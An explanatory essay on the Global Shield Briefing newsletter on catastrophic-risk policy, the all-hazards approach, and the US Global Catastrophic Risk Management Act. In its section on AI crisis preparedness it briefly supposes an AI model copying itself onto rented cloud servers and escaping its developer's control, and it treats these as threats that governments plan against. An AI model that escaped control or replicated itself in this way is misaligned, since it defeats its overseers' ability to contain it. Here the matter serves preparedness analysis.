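# Rumtin Sepasspour's newsletter on global catastrophic risk policy

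## What the newsletter is, who writes it and what an issue contains

The Global Shield Briefing is an email newsletter that covers government policy, research and news on global catastrophic risk. Its publisher, Global Shield, is an advocacy organisation in Washington that presses governments to do more about such risks. The briefing began around 2022 as the newsletter of GCRpolicy, a project with a website and a database of policy ideas. Global Shield is the listed author, but the newsletter is usually associated with Rumtin Sepasspour, a former Australian government policy officer and intelligence analyst.

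### The risks in question

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event or process that seriously harms humanity on a global scale. Existential risks are the most extreme GCRs, those that threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Global catastrophic risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, gives a natural pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people as an example of a less extreme catastrophe. According to the entry, someone who cares mainly about extinction might still worry about such disasters, because they can raise existential risk indirectly by destabilising political systems and making war or totalitarian government more likely.

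Researchers disagree about how severe an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. Cremades (2026), introducing a survey of emerging risks in the journal *One Earth*, sets the threshold at roughly an event that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt the systems people depend on, such as food, energy or governance. A quarter of humanity is about two billion people, so the pandemic in the EA Forum example could qualify only through disruption. Including disruption makes the subject much wider, because it brings in weak states and fragile trade networks.

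Lists of these risks now regularly include artificial intelligence (AI). The Doomsday Clock is a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (January 2026) set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The statement includes AI alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, but describes only AI's threat as "potential".

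The *One Earth* survey places AI higher. Five of its top 15 issues centre on AI, including the first, the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems. But Cremades and colleagues were looking for emerging or neglected contributors to catastrophe, so first place does not mean that AI is the largest risk overall. The list mostly presents AI as something that makes other dangers worse, such as arms races in bioengineering or autonomous weapons without adequate oversight. None of the 15 titles mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others treat superintelligence as a danger in its own right. Founders Pledge, a charity that guides entrepreneurs' giving, names it alongside nuclear war and extreme pandemics in *Reducing global risks*.

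Some of the hazards have nothing to do with technology. In 2022 the US Congress required a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk. In the work that followed, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed asteroid and comet impacts and supervolcanoes alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics and rapid climate change. A newsletter on the whole field has to cover hazards that differ widely in their timescales, the experts who study them and the ministries responsible for them.

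### Sepasspour, GCRpolicy and Global Shield

Sepasspour previously worked for the Australian government, as a policy officer in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and as an intelligence analyst with the Department of Defence, according to *Rumtin Sepasspour*, a profile page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Sepasspour is a research affiliate at CSER and leads a project, funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to strengthen the capability of the research community on existential and global catastrophic risk. The profile also lists Sepasspour as a board member of the Commission for the Human Future, an Australian body. It doesn't mention a post at GCRpolicy or Global Shield, so it doesn't show what Sepasspour's position was at either, or how much of the newsletter Sepasspour writes.

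The signed articles are a safer guide to Sepasspour's personal views. In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (2023), Sepasspour traced nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather to common drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. An all-hazards approach is policy designed to reduce several catastrophic risks at once. In a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sepasspour and Courtney Tee objected to managing global threats separately and defended the "slow, and at times boring work of risk governance". Both articles argue for a particular way of organising government rather than neutrally surveying the options.

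GCRpolicy was similarly practical. Its mission, as quoted on P2P Foundation's wiki page *Global Catastrophic Risk Policy*, was to "positively shape government policy on global catastrophic risks". It aimed for major governments to have measures in place by 2030 to understand, prevent, prepare for and respond to these risks. This is more specific than most mission statements, though the page doesn't define which governments count as major or how much preparation would be enough.

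The statement refers to "human-driven" risks. Global Shield's stated remit is wider. In *Global Shield*, a listing on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, the organisation says it seeks policies that address all forms of global catastrophic risk. Taken literally, that includes the asteroids and volcanoes that GCRpolicy's wording left out. The listing also calls Global Shield the world's first international advocacy organisation devoted to the subject. The organisation combines policy research with advocacy tailored to individual countries.

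Six members of Founders Pledge and the charity's own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave the team behind Global Shield $550,000 to fill what the charity calls an urgent funding gap. The money let the team "continue their work and launch the organization", so they were already working together before Global Shield launched. By September 2024 the new organisation was hosting a policy summit attended by members of Congress and representatives of RAND and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

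The larger sum came from a foundation, Open Philanthropy. *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* records two grants totaling $2.32 million over two years, for advocacy that would begin with the United States and Australia. The foundation filed the grants under two of its focus areas, AI risk and biosecurity, which is in some tension with a remit that covers every hazard. This does not show that the donor steers the coverage, but it gives readers a reason to count the items if they want to know whether AI and pandemics crowd out other hazards, such as volcanic risk.

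Global Shield has since expanded beyond its first two countries. It now has a Director of NATO Policy, Jobe Solomon, according to Solomon's contributor biography at RUSI, a British defence think tank. Solomon's job is to turn the resilience commitments under Article 3 of NATO's treaty, which concerns members' own capacity to withstand attack, into enforceable standards and measurable outcomes.

The newsletter's publisher, Global Shield, has a stake in some of the measures the newsletter may cover. For instance, it worked with Congress to secure a review of the plans that keep essential government functions running in a disaster. If an issue covers that review, the report may still be accurate, and an advocate who sat in the meetings may know more than a journalist would. But an interested party will have chosen to include the measure and made any judgment of its importance. The official text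 is a better authority on what a legislature passed.

### Names, price and frequency

The newsletter is published on Substack as Global Shield's Newsletter, and its individual issues are called the Global Shield Briefing. Its earlier name, GCRpolicy, remains in the web address of *Global Shield's Newsletter*, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter. A search under the current name alone could miss references to the early issues. Reletter lists the whole run as one publication, founded four years before June 2026, with Global Shield as the author.

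The directory also wrongly labels the newsletter "weekly". A weekly would have produced more than 200 issues in four years, but Reletter counts 69 up to late May 2026, or about one every three weeks.

The recent pace is slower still. The issue of 24 December 2025 has a full date in its title, while the next four, for February to May 2026, have only a month. There was no January issue. The average over the whole run is about 1.4 issues a month, so Global Shield and its predecessor must have published more often in earlier years than in the first half of 2026.

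The monthly schedule is probably an improvement for general readers, who have less to read, but it suits professionals less well. In the United States, the public often has only 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed federal rule, so someone who depends on a monthly briefing could learn of a proposal after half that time has passed. Lobbyists and officials will need a faster source for anything with a deadline.

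The newsletter should be free to read. Sidestack's directory entry for *Global Shield's Newsletter* lists a paid plan at $8 a month or $80 a year with subscriber-only posts, but Reletter records only free issues. The paid plan may exist only as a setting on the platform, with no subscriber-only posts.

Sidestack's entry also lists five newsletters that Global Shield recommends to its readers, and the selection suggests that it is meant for people in or near government, who may have no prior interest in human extinction. Statecraft is about how policymakers get things done. Geopolitical Dispatch is written by former diplomats for investors and business leaders, and Home & Away is Richard Haass's foreign-policy commentary. AI Policy Perspectives is written by members of Google DeepMind's policy team in a personal capacity. Only Future Matters deals with existential risk itself.

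### How the issues open

Each of the five issues from December 2025 to May 2026 opens with the same line, offering the latest policy, research and news on global catastrophic risk, followed by a short commentary. Global Shield starts each commentary with a general thought about risk rather than an event, a bill or a single hazard. In March 2026 it explicitly tied that thought to what "this month's briefing highlights", so the opening framed the rest of that issue.

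These openings contain judgement from the first sentence. The May issue's claim that the world "lurches from one shock to another" is an opinion, even if a widely shared one. The issues carry no personal byline in the directory, so the opinion belongs to Global Shield.

The December issue reviewed the year with questions about whether global risk was increasing or decreasing, whether preparedness was building or declining, and whether governance was getting stronger. It is useful to separate these questions because risk and preparedness can rise together, as when a country stockpiles protective equipment while the chance of a pandemic goes up. The Doomsday Clock, which moved to its record position a month later, combines everything into one number of seconds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed a failure of leadership for the change, so the clock reflects conduct as well as danger,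 and nobody can tell from it how much each contributed to the movement.

The February issue covered the risk lists and assessments that scientists, think tanks, risk specialists and geopolitical consultants publish at the start of every year. These are hard to compare. The clock reflects a board's overall judgement, RAND assessed hazards separately, and the *One Earth* survey ranked contributors that its experts considered emerging or neglected. AI could therefore come first in one list and fourth in another even if the people who compiled them agreed.

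In March the focus moved to middle powers, countries with real influence that are not in the first rank. Global Shield granted that strategic competition between major powers had dominated the past decade. Its emphasis on middle powers differs from that of one of its early backers, the fund at Founders Pledge, which concentrates on defusing competition among the great powers and pays for unofficial diplomacy between them. But it fits Global Shield's own work, which began with Australia as one of two target countries and now includes lobbying within NATO. That work depends on governments outside Washington, Beijing and Moscow being able to make a difference. They may well be able to, but Global Shield has an interest in believing so, and a sceptic would want to see cases where a middle power's policy measurably lowered a global risk.

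The opening of the April issue listed perspectives on global catastrophic risk: economic, security, technological, scientific, environmental, humanitarian and ethical. The choice of perspective affects how a government plans. A finance ministry will ask what a pandemic would cost, while a defence ministry will ask whether an enemy could start one, and the two may make separate plans for the same disease. Sepasspour and Tee had made a related complaint in 2024, that governments handle threats in silos.

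By May the theme was the slow forces beneath sudden events, which Global Shield compared to the movement of tectonic plates that people notice only when there is an earthquake. Sepasspour made a similar argument in the 2023 article, where he described separate threats as branching out from common drivers. The idea is too common in the field for this similarity to show that he wrote the issue. Cremades reports that experts in the *One Earth* survey also repeatedly mentioned shared drivers, including fragile supply chains, institutions unable to coordinate, and AI pushed into military and media systems. On that view, governments that deal with threats one at a time will keep facing new ones with the same causes.

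## Choosing and sorting policies across different risks

Anyone tracking government action on global catastrophic risk must first decide which policies count. A vaccine stockpile and a treaty limiting nuclear warheads clearly do. Other measures are harder to classify because they aren't aimed at a particular hazard. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which advises on the long-term effects of new laws. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures looks for issues that may soon emerge. *Climate change, pandemics, biodiversity loss* (Recchia and Belfield, 2019) counts both as progress on extreme risks.

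Someone tracking policies who includes only measures aimed at a named hazard will miss both bodies, but including everything that makes a country more resilient would mean following road repairs and school budgets too. Sepasspour's work on the all-hazards approach gives a reason to include measures like the Finnish and Singaporean ones, since they may lower several catastrophic risks at once.

### The argument for an all-hazards approach

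Sepasspour made the case at length in "All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk", a 2023 report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank. GCRI's *Publications* page lists him as the only author, and the institute notes there that its authors speak for themselves. He presented the argument to a wider readership in a 2023 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which also published his 2024 article with Tee under the headline "Global threats don't happen in silos. They shouldn't be managed separately, either."

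In its summary of the report, GCRI says that governments often deal with one risk at a time and so miss opportunities to adopt measures that would address several together. Sepasspour thinks such measures exist, for reasons to do with the causes of catastrophes, their effects and how governments respond to them.

He points to causes that different risks share, such as geopolitical competition. If two rival powers trusted each other more, they might be less likely to fight a nuclear war or rush out unsafe AI. Risks can also share effects. A large volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could both darken the sky and ruin harvests, so one plan for feeding people without normal farming would help after either. GCRI's researchers had worked on that problem for years before the report, including in a 2016 paper on alternative foods. Responses overlap too, since almost any disaster requires a government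 to establish who is in charge, keep communications working and tell the public what to do.

The argument from effects and responses is stronger than the argument from causes. Knowing a shared cause helps policymakers only if they can act on it. Sepasspour counts economic growth among his drivers, but no government is likely to give up growth to reduce the chance of a pandemic, and nobody has a dependable method for reducing rivalry between great powers. Food reserves and emergency communications, by contrast, are ordinary purchases for a ministry.

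Another reason to look across risks is that a measure against one hazard can worsen another. In 2019, Seth Baum of GCRI analysed a clear case, the use of nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. Somebody has to weigh both risks together, because a space agency that thought only about asteroids might want to keep such explosives ready, while an arms control office would worry about who else might use them.

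### The Cambridge series of 2019

Policies can be sorted by what a government does rather than by hazard. An early set of such headings came from CSER, the Cambridge centre, which released the report *Managing global catastrophic risks: Part 1 Understand* in August 2019. CSER planned further parts on how governments could mitigate these risks, prepare for them, respond to them and communicate about them.

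The first part contains 59 options for understanding risk better, grouped under five "pillars": an integrated understanding of extreme risks, better futures analysis, better risk management, more scientific and research capability inside government, and decision-making that turns warnings about the future into laws and policies. None of the pillars is specific to AI, disease or nuclear weapons, although the series was meant for all three. They already amounted to an all-hazards programme four years before Sepasspour's report.

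CSER traced the problem to politics and bureaucracy. Political leaders have little incentive to think beyond the short run, especially when vested interests are involved, and officials may lack technical expertise or be slow to take up new issues. This helps explain why the series began with understanding. But understanding is also the least expensive part of the job, and a government could adopt all 59 options and still lack vaccines, spare food and the power to stop a dangerous AI system.

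The evidence that Sepasspour wrote the 2019 report is circumstantial. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks*, attributes the report to CSER's researchers without naming an author. In its account of that year's work, CSER lists Sepasspour, then a foreign policy adviser in the Australian prime minister's office, as a visitor for four months from the end of April. The report came out near the end of his stay.

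A reprint of the press release, *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019), directs readers to GCRpolicy's website for more information, so the site was running about three years before the newsletter began. GCRpolicy's mission statement, as the P2P Foundation quotes it, also repeats CSER's description of the risks almost word for word. Sepasspour very probably worked on the report, but he was not necessarily its sole author, so CSER is the safer name to cite.

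### The database of policy ideas

GCRpolicy later collected proposals on a larger scale in its *Policy ideas database* (2022), which sorted recommendations from existential risk studies into categories. An AI-generated catalogue abstract gives the criteria as "specific, feasible, and effective", but this is weak evidence of how strictly the compilers applied them.

At its release the database held 257 ideas, alongside a list of 338 academic articles and reports published since 2016. Commenters on the EA Forum announcement, *Release of existential risk policy database*, welcomed the database but wanted the ideas evaluated. One suggested that experts rank the proposals within a category, such as AI, by likely impact and how neglected and tractable they were. If nobody had yet done this, "effective" can only have meant that an idea looked promising to the people who added it. An expert network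 run from CSER did offer some outside scrutiny. CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR* mentions feedback on "a GCR Policy Ideas database" among the network members' activities.

Existential risk researchers wrote the proposals in the database, so it shows what that field wanted from governments but is a poor guide to what governments were already doing. A finance ministry's plan to keep payments working in a long power cut might do a lot of good after a catastrophe, but it would be in the database only if a researcher in the field had recommended it.

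*Submit an Idea to AIPolicyIdeas.com*, a form for a separate database of AI proposals, let contributors choose how widely to share an idea. A "public" idea would also appear on GCRpolicy's website. A "semi-public" one would go into a non-public version of GCRpolicy's database, which about 20 people in the field and outside researchers could see on request. This choice probably encouraged people to share unfinished proposals. It also meant that outsiders could not tell from the public list which ideas the field was discussing privately.

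### A worked example: the national risk assessment

A national risk assessment is the standard example of an all-hazards policy, so it is a good test of the approach. Officials list the dangers facing a country, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and use the results to decide what to prepare for. Recchia and Belfield called the United Kingdom a world leader in these assessments. Its assessment covered natural disasters, pandemics, cyberattacks, space weather and infrastructure collapse, and it helped local emergency services prepare for the most damaging scenarios.

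Their article appeared in November 2019, just before COVID-19 showed that a good risk assessment does not guarantee a good response. Influenza had been at the top of the UK's risk register since 2008. But in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that the response was ineffective because planners had prepared for the wrong disease and did not anticipate a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. An assessment can win attention and money for pandemic preparedness, but governments still have to produce vaccines and do the harder work of planning for pathogens that behave differently from the last one.

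For nuclear risk, the assessment would mainly help officials prepare for the consequences. They could work out how long a country's food would last if a war elsewhere stopped its imports, or which hospitals would still have power. They could also separate deliberate, mistaken, accidental and terrorist use, as CSER does, because these call for different precautions. Guarding nuclear material, for example, can stop a terrorist but not a false alarm in a missile warning system. The assessment would not reduce the number of warheads, and a country without nuclear weapons has little direct control over whether others use theirs.

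AI fits the UK's risk assessment process least well. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also requires a likelihood estimate for each risk, but experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. The two-year limit and the need for an estimate may be more serious obstacles than the likelihood threshold, since some forecasts put severe AI risks well above that threshold. The UK government treats AI as a chronic driver of other risks rather than as a possible acute emergency.

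An assessment with a longer horizon would still be useful for AI. It could make one ministry responsible and show which power stations or hospitals depend on the same AI system. But it would not give that ministry the staff to examine a model or the legal power to order a data centre to shut the model down.

The UK now has a second exercise that fills part of the gap. In the National Capabilities Assessment, officials test what the government can do in a crisis, without first having to agree on which crisis is most likely. The 2026 round covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. The assessment is also an all-hazards measure, and it is probably the more useful of the two exercises for AI. Officials can quickly find out whether anyone has the authority to act if an AI system escapes its developer's control, even if they never agree on how likely that is.

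### The case for policy aimed at one hazard

The hardest problem for an all-hazards approach is that some of the most important measures apply to only one danger. For example, AI safety institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. Drug regulators also test products before sale, but nuclear and asteroid policy have no equivalent, and a general emergency office would need specialists to test AI models.

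Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Somebody would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge, with access to the cloud companies and the power to order a shutdown. A flood plan provides for none of this. Leaving the response to AI companies is also risky, because their published danger thresholds differ substantially and outsiders can't reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

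The same researchers tried to measure how much of the response to an AI crisis existing institutions could handle. They considered four threats: AI-enabled biological attacks, AI-enabled cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each threat they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, for instance in whether the harm was intended. They rated 13 government capabilities against every scenario, asking among other things whether the government could use each one in time and whether anything could substitute for it.

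Existing institutions could partly absorb the biological and cyber crises but did much worse on loss of control and concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the whole response could fail if just one of them was missing. The biological scenarios had few such weak points.

This supports AI-specific policy, but another result favours Sepasspour. When the researchers looked for capabilities that would help in many scenarios without doing much harm, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. Both are useful in almost any disaster. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis outright. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, against 32 per cent for containing AI systems already in use. General coordination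 was rarely enough to end a crisis, though it helped in more scenarios than containment did.

These numbers are weak evidence because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had identified, rated each at most twice, and did the rating itself. The researchers themselves treat the ranking as tentative. But the distinction between what usually helps and what decides the outcome is good, and worth testing on pandemics and nuclear war.

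All-hazards planning can also become lopsided, favouring whichever danger most worries officials when they choose the planning scenarios. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once drew up a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list was therefore skewed towards terrorism, even though it was supposed to serve the whole country in any emergency.

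### Replacement or complement

Sepasspour is best read as calling for all-hazards policy in addition to hazard-specific policy. According to GCRI's summary, governments overlook measures that work across risks, and a government can correct that without closing its AI safety institute. The 2024 headline is a blunter, outright rejection of separate management, but managing risks together need not mean merging the people who work on them. One office could coordinate AI testers and pandemic planners while each group kept its own staff and methods.

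GCRpolicy's own practice is consistent with this. Its database had a category for AI and accepted proposals from a database devoted to AI alone. In its federal assessment, RAND likewise concluded that risk management should fit the hazard, which allows shared measures for similar hazards.

People still disagree about whether specialised or general policies should come first. A government that can afford twenty new officials has to decide how many will examine AI models and how many will improve general emergency planning. In most countries, AI specialists look like the better first investment, because general emergency offices already exist and can be improved, while the ability to examine or contain an advanced model often has to be built from nothing. The balance may be different for nuclear war, where specialised diplomacy is long established and well staffed but planning for food after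 a war is not.

A practical way to record policies is to give each measure two labels, one for the hazard and one for what the government is doing about it. Model testing would be labeled "AI" and "prevention", and a national risk assessment "all hazards" and "understanding". The all-hazards label matters most to readers who count the newsletter's items by hazard. Entering a risk assessment under every hazard it covers would make volcanoes seem to get as much attention as AI, while leaving it out would omit the kind of policy that Sepasspour has spent the most effort defending.

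## Following government action from proposal to result

A measure's results usually become clear only long after it is announced. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (GCRMA) of 2022 is a good example to follow because this US law covers the newsletter's whole subject and agencies have had nearly four years to carry it out. Global Shield also campaigns on the law, so the example shows what can go wrong when an advocate reports on its own cause.

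### The bill, and what Congress left out

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. An article on the defence news site Breaking Defense argued for it. Federal agencies each worked on their own part of the problem, with different priorities and resources. Nobody had ever made a whole-of-government assessment of global catastrophic risks to the United States, or a plan for dealing with one.

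The bill went further than the eventual law. According to U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*, it would have set up an interagency committee to identify the risks and estimate their likelihood. The committee would then have reported on the adequacy of continuity of operations plans, which keep essential government functions running in a disaster. A House version followed on 28 July. Its main purpose was to establish the same kind of committee, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill-tracking page, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*.

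Congress passed the GCRMA that December as part of the annual defence authorisation act, without the committee or the continuity report. It gave the work instead to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Coverage from the summer of 2022 therefore describes provisions that never became law.

Losing the committee may matter less than it seems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* argued that an interagency task force would be responsible for keeping preparedness plans up to date. But Congress created a similar body in 2009 to oversee the Defense Production Act, and Global Shield's executive director, Jared Brown, told senators in 2025 that it had failed to produce regular, timely reports.

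### What the law requires

The law is in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. Many researchers would also count the risk of a lasting world dictatorship that left most people alive.

The law's best-known requirement is a report to four committees of Congress. The Secretary and the FEMA administrator must consult senior officials from across the government, including NASA, the Treasury and the Geological Survey. The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. The report must also include a comprehensive list of potential threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly within ten years.

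The other duties get less attention, though they are closer to actual preparation:

| Duty | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report on global catastrophic and existential risk | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Catastrophe annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan | Secretary, with FEMA and other agencies | None |
| National exercise to test the strategy in the annex | FEMA administrator | One year after the annex |
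| Recommendations to Congress on readiness and extra powers | Secretary, with FEMA and other agencies | None |
| Report on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary, with FEMA | One year after the exercise |

Federal Interagency Operational Plans describe how US agencies work together in emergencies. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, which the law defines to include food, water, shelter, communications, health services and public safety. Planners have to assume that critical infrastructure is down, that state and local governments are largely inoperable, and that the armed forces are too busy with a conflict to help much. Few ordinary disaster plans assume conditions this bad. The strategy also has to encourage people to depend less on government relief, which is realistic under those assumptions. This makes the annex an all-hazards measure in the sense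 Sepasspour recommends.

The weak point is that the annex has no deadline. The one-year period for the exercise begins only when the annex exists, and the period for the final report begins only after the exercise. If the department never writes the annex, neither the exercise nor the report falls due, and officials can leave most of the preparation undone without missing a deadline.

The Secretary would also get no new powers, except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The GCRMA would let the department ask the Department of Energy how it would cope with a months-long blackout, but not order it to prepare for one.

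### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked RAND to do the research for the assessment. RAND did it through a research centre it runs for the department.

Global Shield held its September 2024 policy summit nine months after the first report was due. According to Founders Pledge, it was held to discuss how the government was implementing the GCRMA and what Congress could do next. FEMA and RAND, which were responsible for the work, attended along with members of Congress.

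RAND released its assessment that autumn and announced it on 31 October in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), an issue of its policy newsletter.

Five of RAND's six subjects, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts, come from the law's list of examples. The sixth is AI, which the law does not name. It refers instead to "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". RAND's choice gave AI the same standing as nuclear war in a federal assessment and left every other emerging technology without its own heading.

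RAND considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capability. Looking beyond deaths is particularly useful for AI, because a death toll might reflect very little of the harm if people lost the ability to run their own institutions. RAND also considered how widely each hazard's consequences would spread and how uncertain the probabilities were. It discussed ethics, including utilitarianism and the arguments against it, since people who agree about the odds of a catastrophe can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

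RAND found that global catastrophic risk overall had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. This answers the law's question about the ten-year trend, though it is much easier to say whether risk will rise than to put a number on it.

RAND advises fitting risk management to the hazard. Astronomers can track an asteroid, for example, and a space agency might deflect it. Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting, so governments can only prepare for the consequences. Because people build AI, governments have a chance to intervene with developers before any harm occurs, but they need to know what the developers are building.

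The AI part of the assessment will also go out of date fastest. The next report is not due until December 2033, when an estimate of asteroid risk will probably still be usable but a 2024 assessment of AI will not. The GCRMA calls for the Secretary to propose better ways of assessing the risks on an ongoing basis, so the department could recommend more frequent updates for AI without waiting for Congress to change the law.

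### The report to Congress, and afterwards

Accounts differ on whether RAND's assessment and the Department of Homeland Security's report are the same document. Founders Pledge treats them as separate, with RAND's work as the basis for the department's "own report to Congress". Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, says the department published the assessment and calls it the department's first.

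The law requires a comprehensive list of more than six threats, so the department would have needed to go beyond the six subjects in RAND's assessment to comply. The Secretary must send the report to the congressional committees but does not have to publish it. RAND's assessment is therefore good evidence of what information the department had, but weaker evidence of what it told Congress.

RAND published about ten months after the deadline, so the first report was also late if the department waited for RAND to finish. The delay did little harm in a ten-year cycle, but it is a poor sign for the duties that have no deadline.

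The reporting requirement was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*, an online summary of that part of the Code, but this shows only that Congress had not repealed it. Better evidence of implementation would be the annex in the current operational plans, followed by a record of the national exercise. Without those, the GCRMA has produced an assessment of catastrophic risk but not the preparation meant to accompany it.

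### The review of continuity plans

The continuity report that Congress dropped in 2022 seems to have returned as the review that Global Shield worked with Congress to secure. Founders Pledge calls the current COOP plans outdated and in need of major revision.

Founders Pledge does not name the law that requires this review, the agency responsible or the due date, and a reader needs all three to track it. A reader who finds the review in the newsletter should look for a section number first, because Congress can require a study by law or request one in a committee report, which is not legally binding.

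After a review, agencies would still have to rewrite the plans, train staff and test whether the backup offices work. Governments keep much of their continuity planning secret, so outsiders may never see the results.

### Global Shield as a campaigner

The clearest example of Global Shield's campaigning is its work on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. The DPA lets the US government put its orders for critical goods ahead of other customers' and pay companies to expand production. In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Brown (2025) asked the Senate banking committee to renew the law before it expired on 30 September 2025.

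Brown also wanted a simpler process for voluntary agreements, which protect companies from antitrust and contract claims when they cooperate in a crisis. He asked Congress to revive the National Defense Executive Reserve, a Cold War scheme that trained people from industry to work in government during an emergency. He proposed a secure register of every use of the DPA, partly because the Department of Defense reportedly uses the power to prioritise orders hundreds of thousands of times a year.

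These are reasonable proposals, and Brown openly acknowledged a weakness in the DPA. The government can order a company to make something, but the order is useless if the company doesn't have a factory that can make it. He was less measured about renewing the DPA, calling its powers "existentially necessary for our future".

The newsletter's publisher has therefore taken a side, so an item on the DPA might leave out the case against renewal or the cost of the register. Readers can check how long the powers last in the sunset clause, section 4564 of title 50 of the US Code.

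AI policy was not part of this campaign. Brown named nuclear war, severe pandemics, chemical and biological attacks, hurricanes and earthquakes in his testimony, but not AI. The first lines of the five issues that Reletter lists from December 2025 to May 2026 don't mention an AI law or regulation either, though the full issues might. The testimony is slight evidence against the suspicion that a funder's interest in AI decides what Global Shield works on, but one piece of testimony about industrial supply can't show what the organisation thinks about AI.

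### Claims of influence

Founders Pledge makes a much bigger claim for Global Shield in its fundraising appeal *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, writing that the group "has already driven Congressional action, leading to RAND's assessment" and securing the continuity review.

The part about RAND is very doubtful. In December 2022, Congress required an assessment, and the department and FEMA commissioned RAND's work to meet that requirement. The September 2024 summit came too late to have prompted a study that RAND published by the end of October. In its other, more careful account, the charity says only that RAND published its assessment after the summit.

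Global Shield could have had a smaller influence. The deadline had already passed, and having members of Congress in the room might have encouraged officials to finish. Members of Global Shield's team might also have worked on the 2022 bill before the organisation launched. Either possibility would need evidence, such as a statement from a Senate office or correspondence with the department. Brown told senators that Congress had passed the GCRMA, and didn't claim any part in it.

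The claim about the continuity review is more plausible, because Founders Pledge describes Global Shield working directly with Congress on it. But the idea was already in the 2022 bill, so Global Shield may deserve credit for reviving it.

Founders Pledge funded Global Shield and wrote the appeal to raise more money, so it had two reasons to be generous. The appeal also looks carelessly edited. It lists repowering coal plants in China among the aims of its fund for global catastrophic risks, apparently in text meant for a climate fund. The claim about RAND may just be a loose summary by someone who didn't check the dates.

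Advocacy can also improve a newsletter. Most journalists lose interest in a law once it passes, while an organisation that wants the GCRMA carried out has a reason to notice that an annex is missing. It has less reason to dwell on a review it secured that changed nothing. Readers can probably trust Global Shield to spot neglected duties, but should be more careful when it reports a success.

### Checking an item

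The first thing to find for a US law is its public law number or US Code section. The GCRMA's number is Public Law 117-263, and the notes under each section give the date of enactment. Bills are less reliable because Congress changes them. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) has the same title as the final law but is the version the Senate committee reported, and a search engine may well return it first.

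The next step is to check the verb in the text, because "shall submit" creates a duty, while "may include" leaves the choice to the official. The GCRMA uses both. The Secretary must make recommendations to Congress, but can choose whether to put them in the report that follows the exercise. It also matters whether a deadline is a calendar date or depends on something else happening first.

The next step is to find the result itself, which for the GCRMA means the assessment, the annex and the record of the exercise. An agency's announcement that work has begun is not a result, and neither is a summit about implementation. Readers can check what the newsletter says about RAND's conclusions against RAND's report, which is free on RAND's website under the number RRA2981-1. Copies and summaries elsewhere can leave out the uncertainties.
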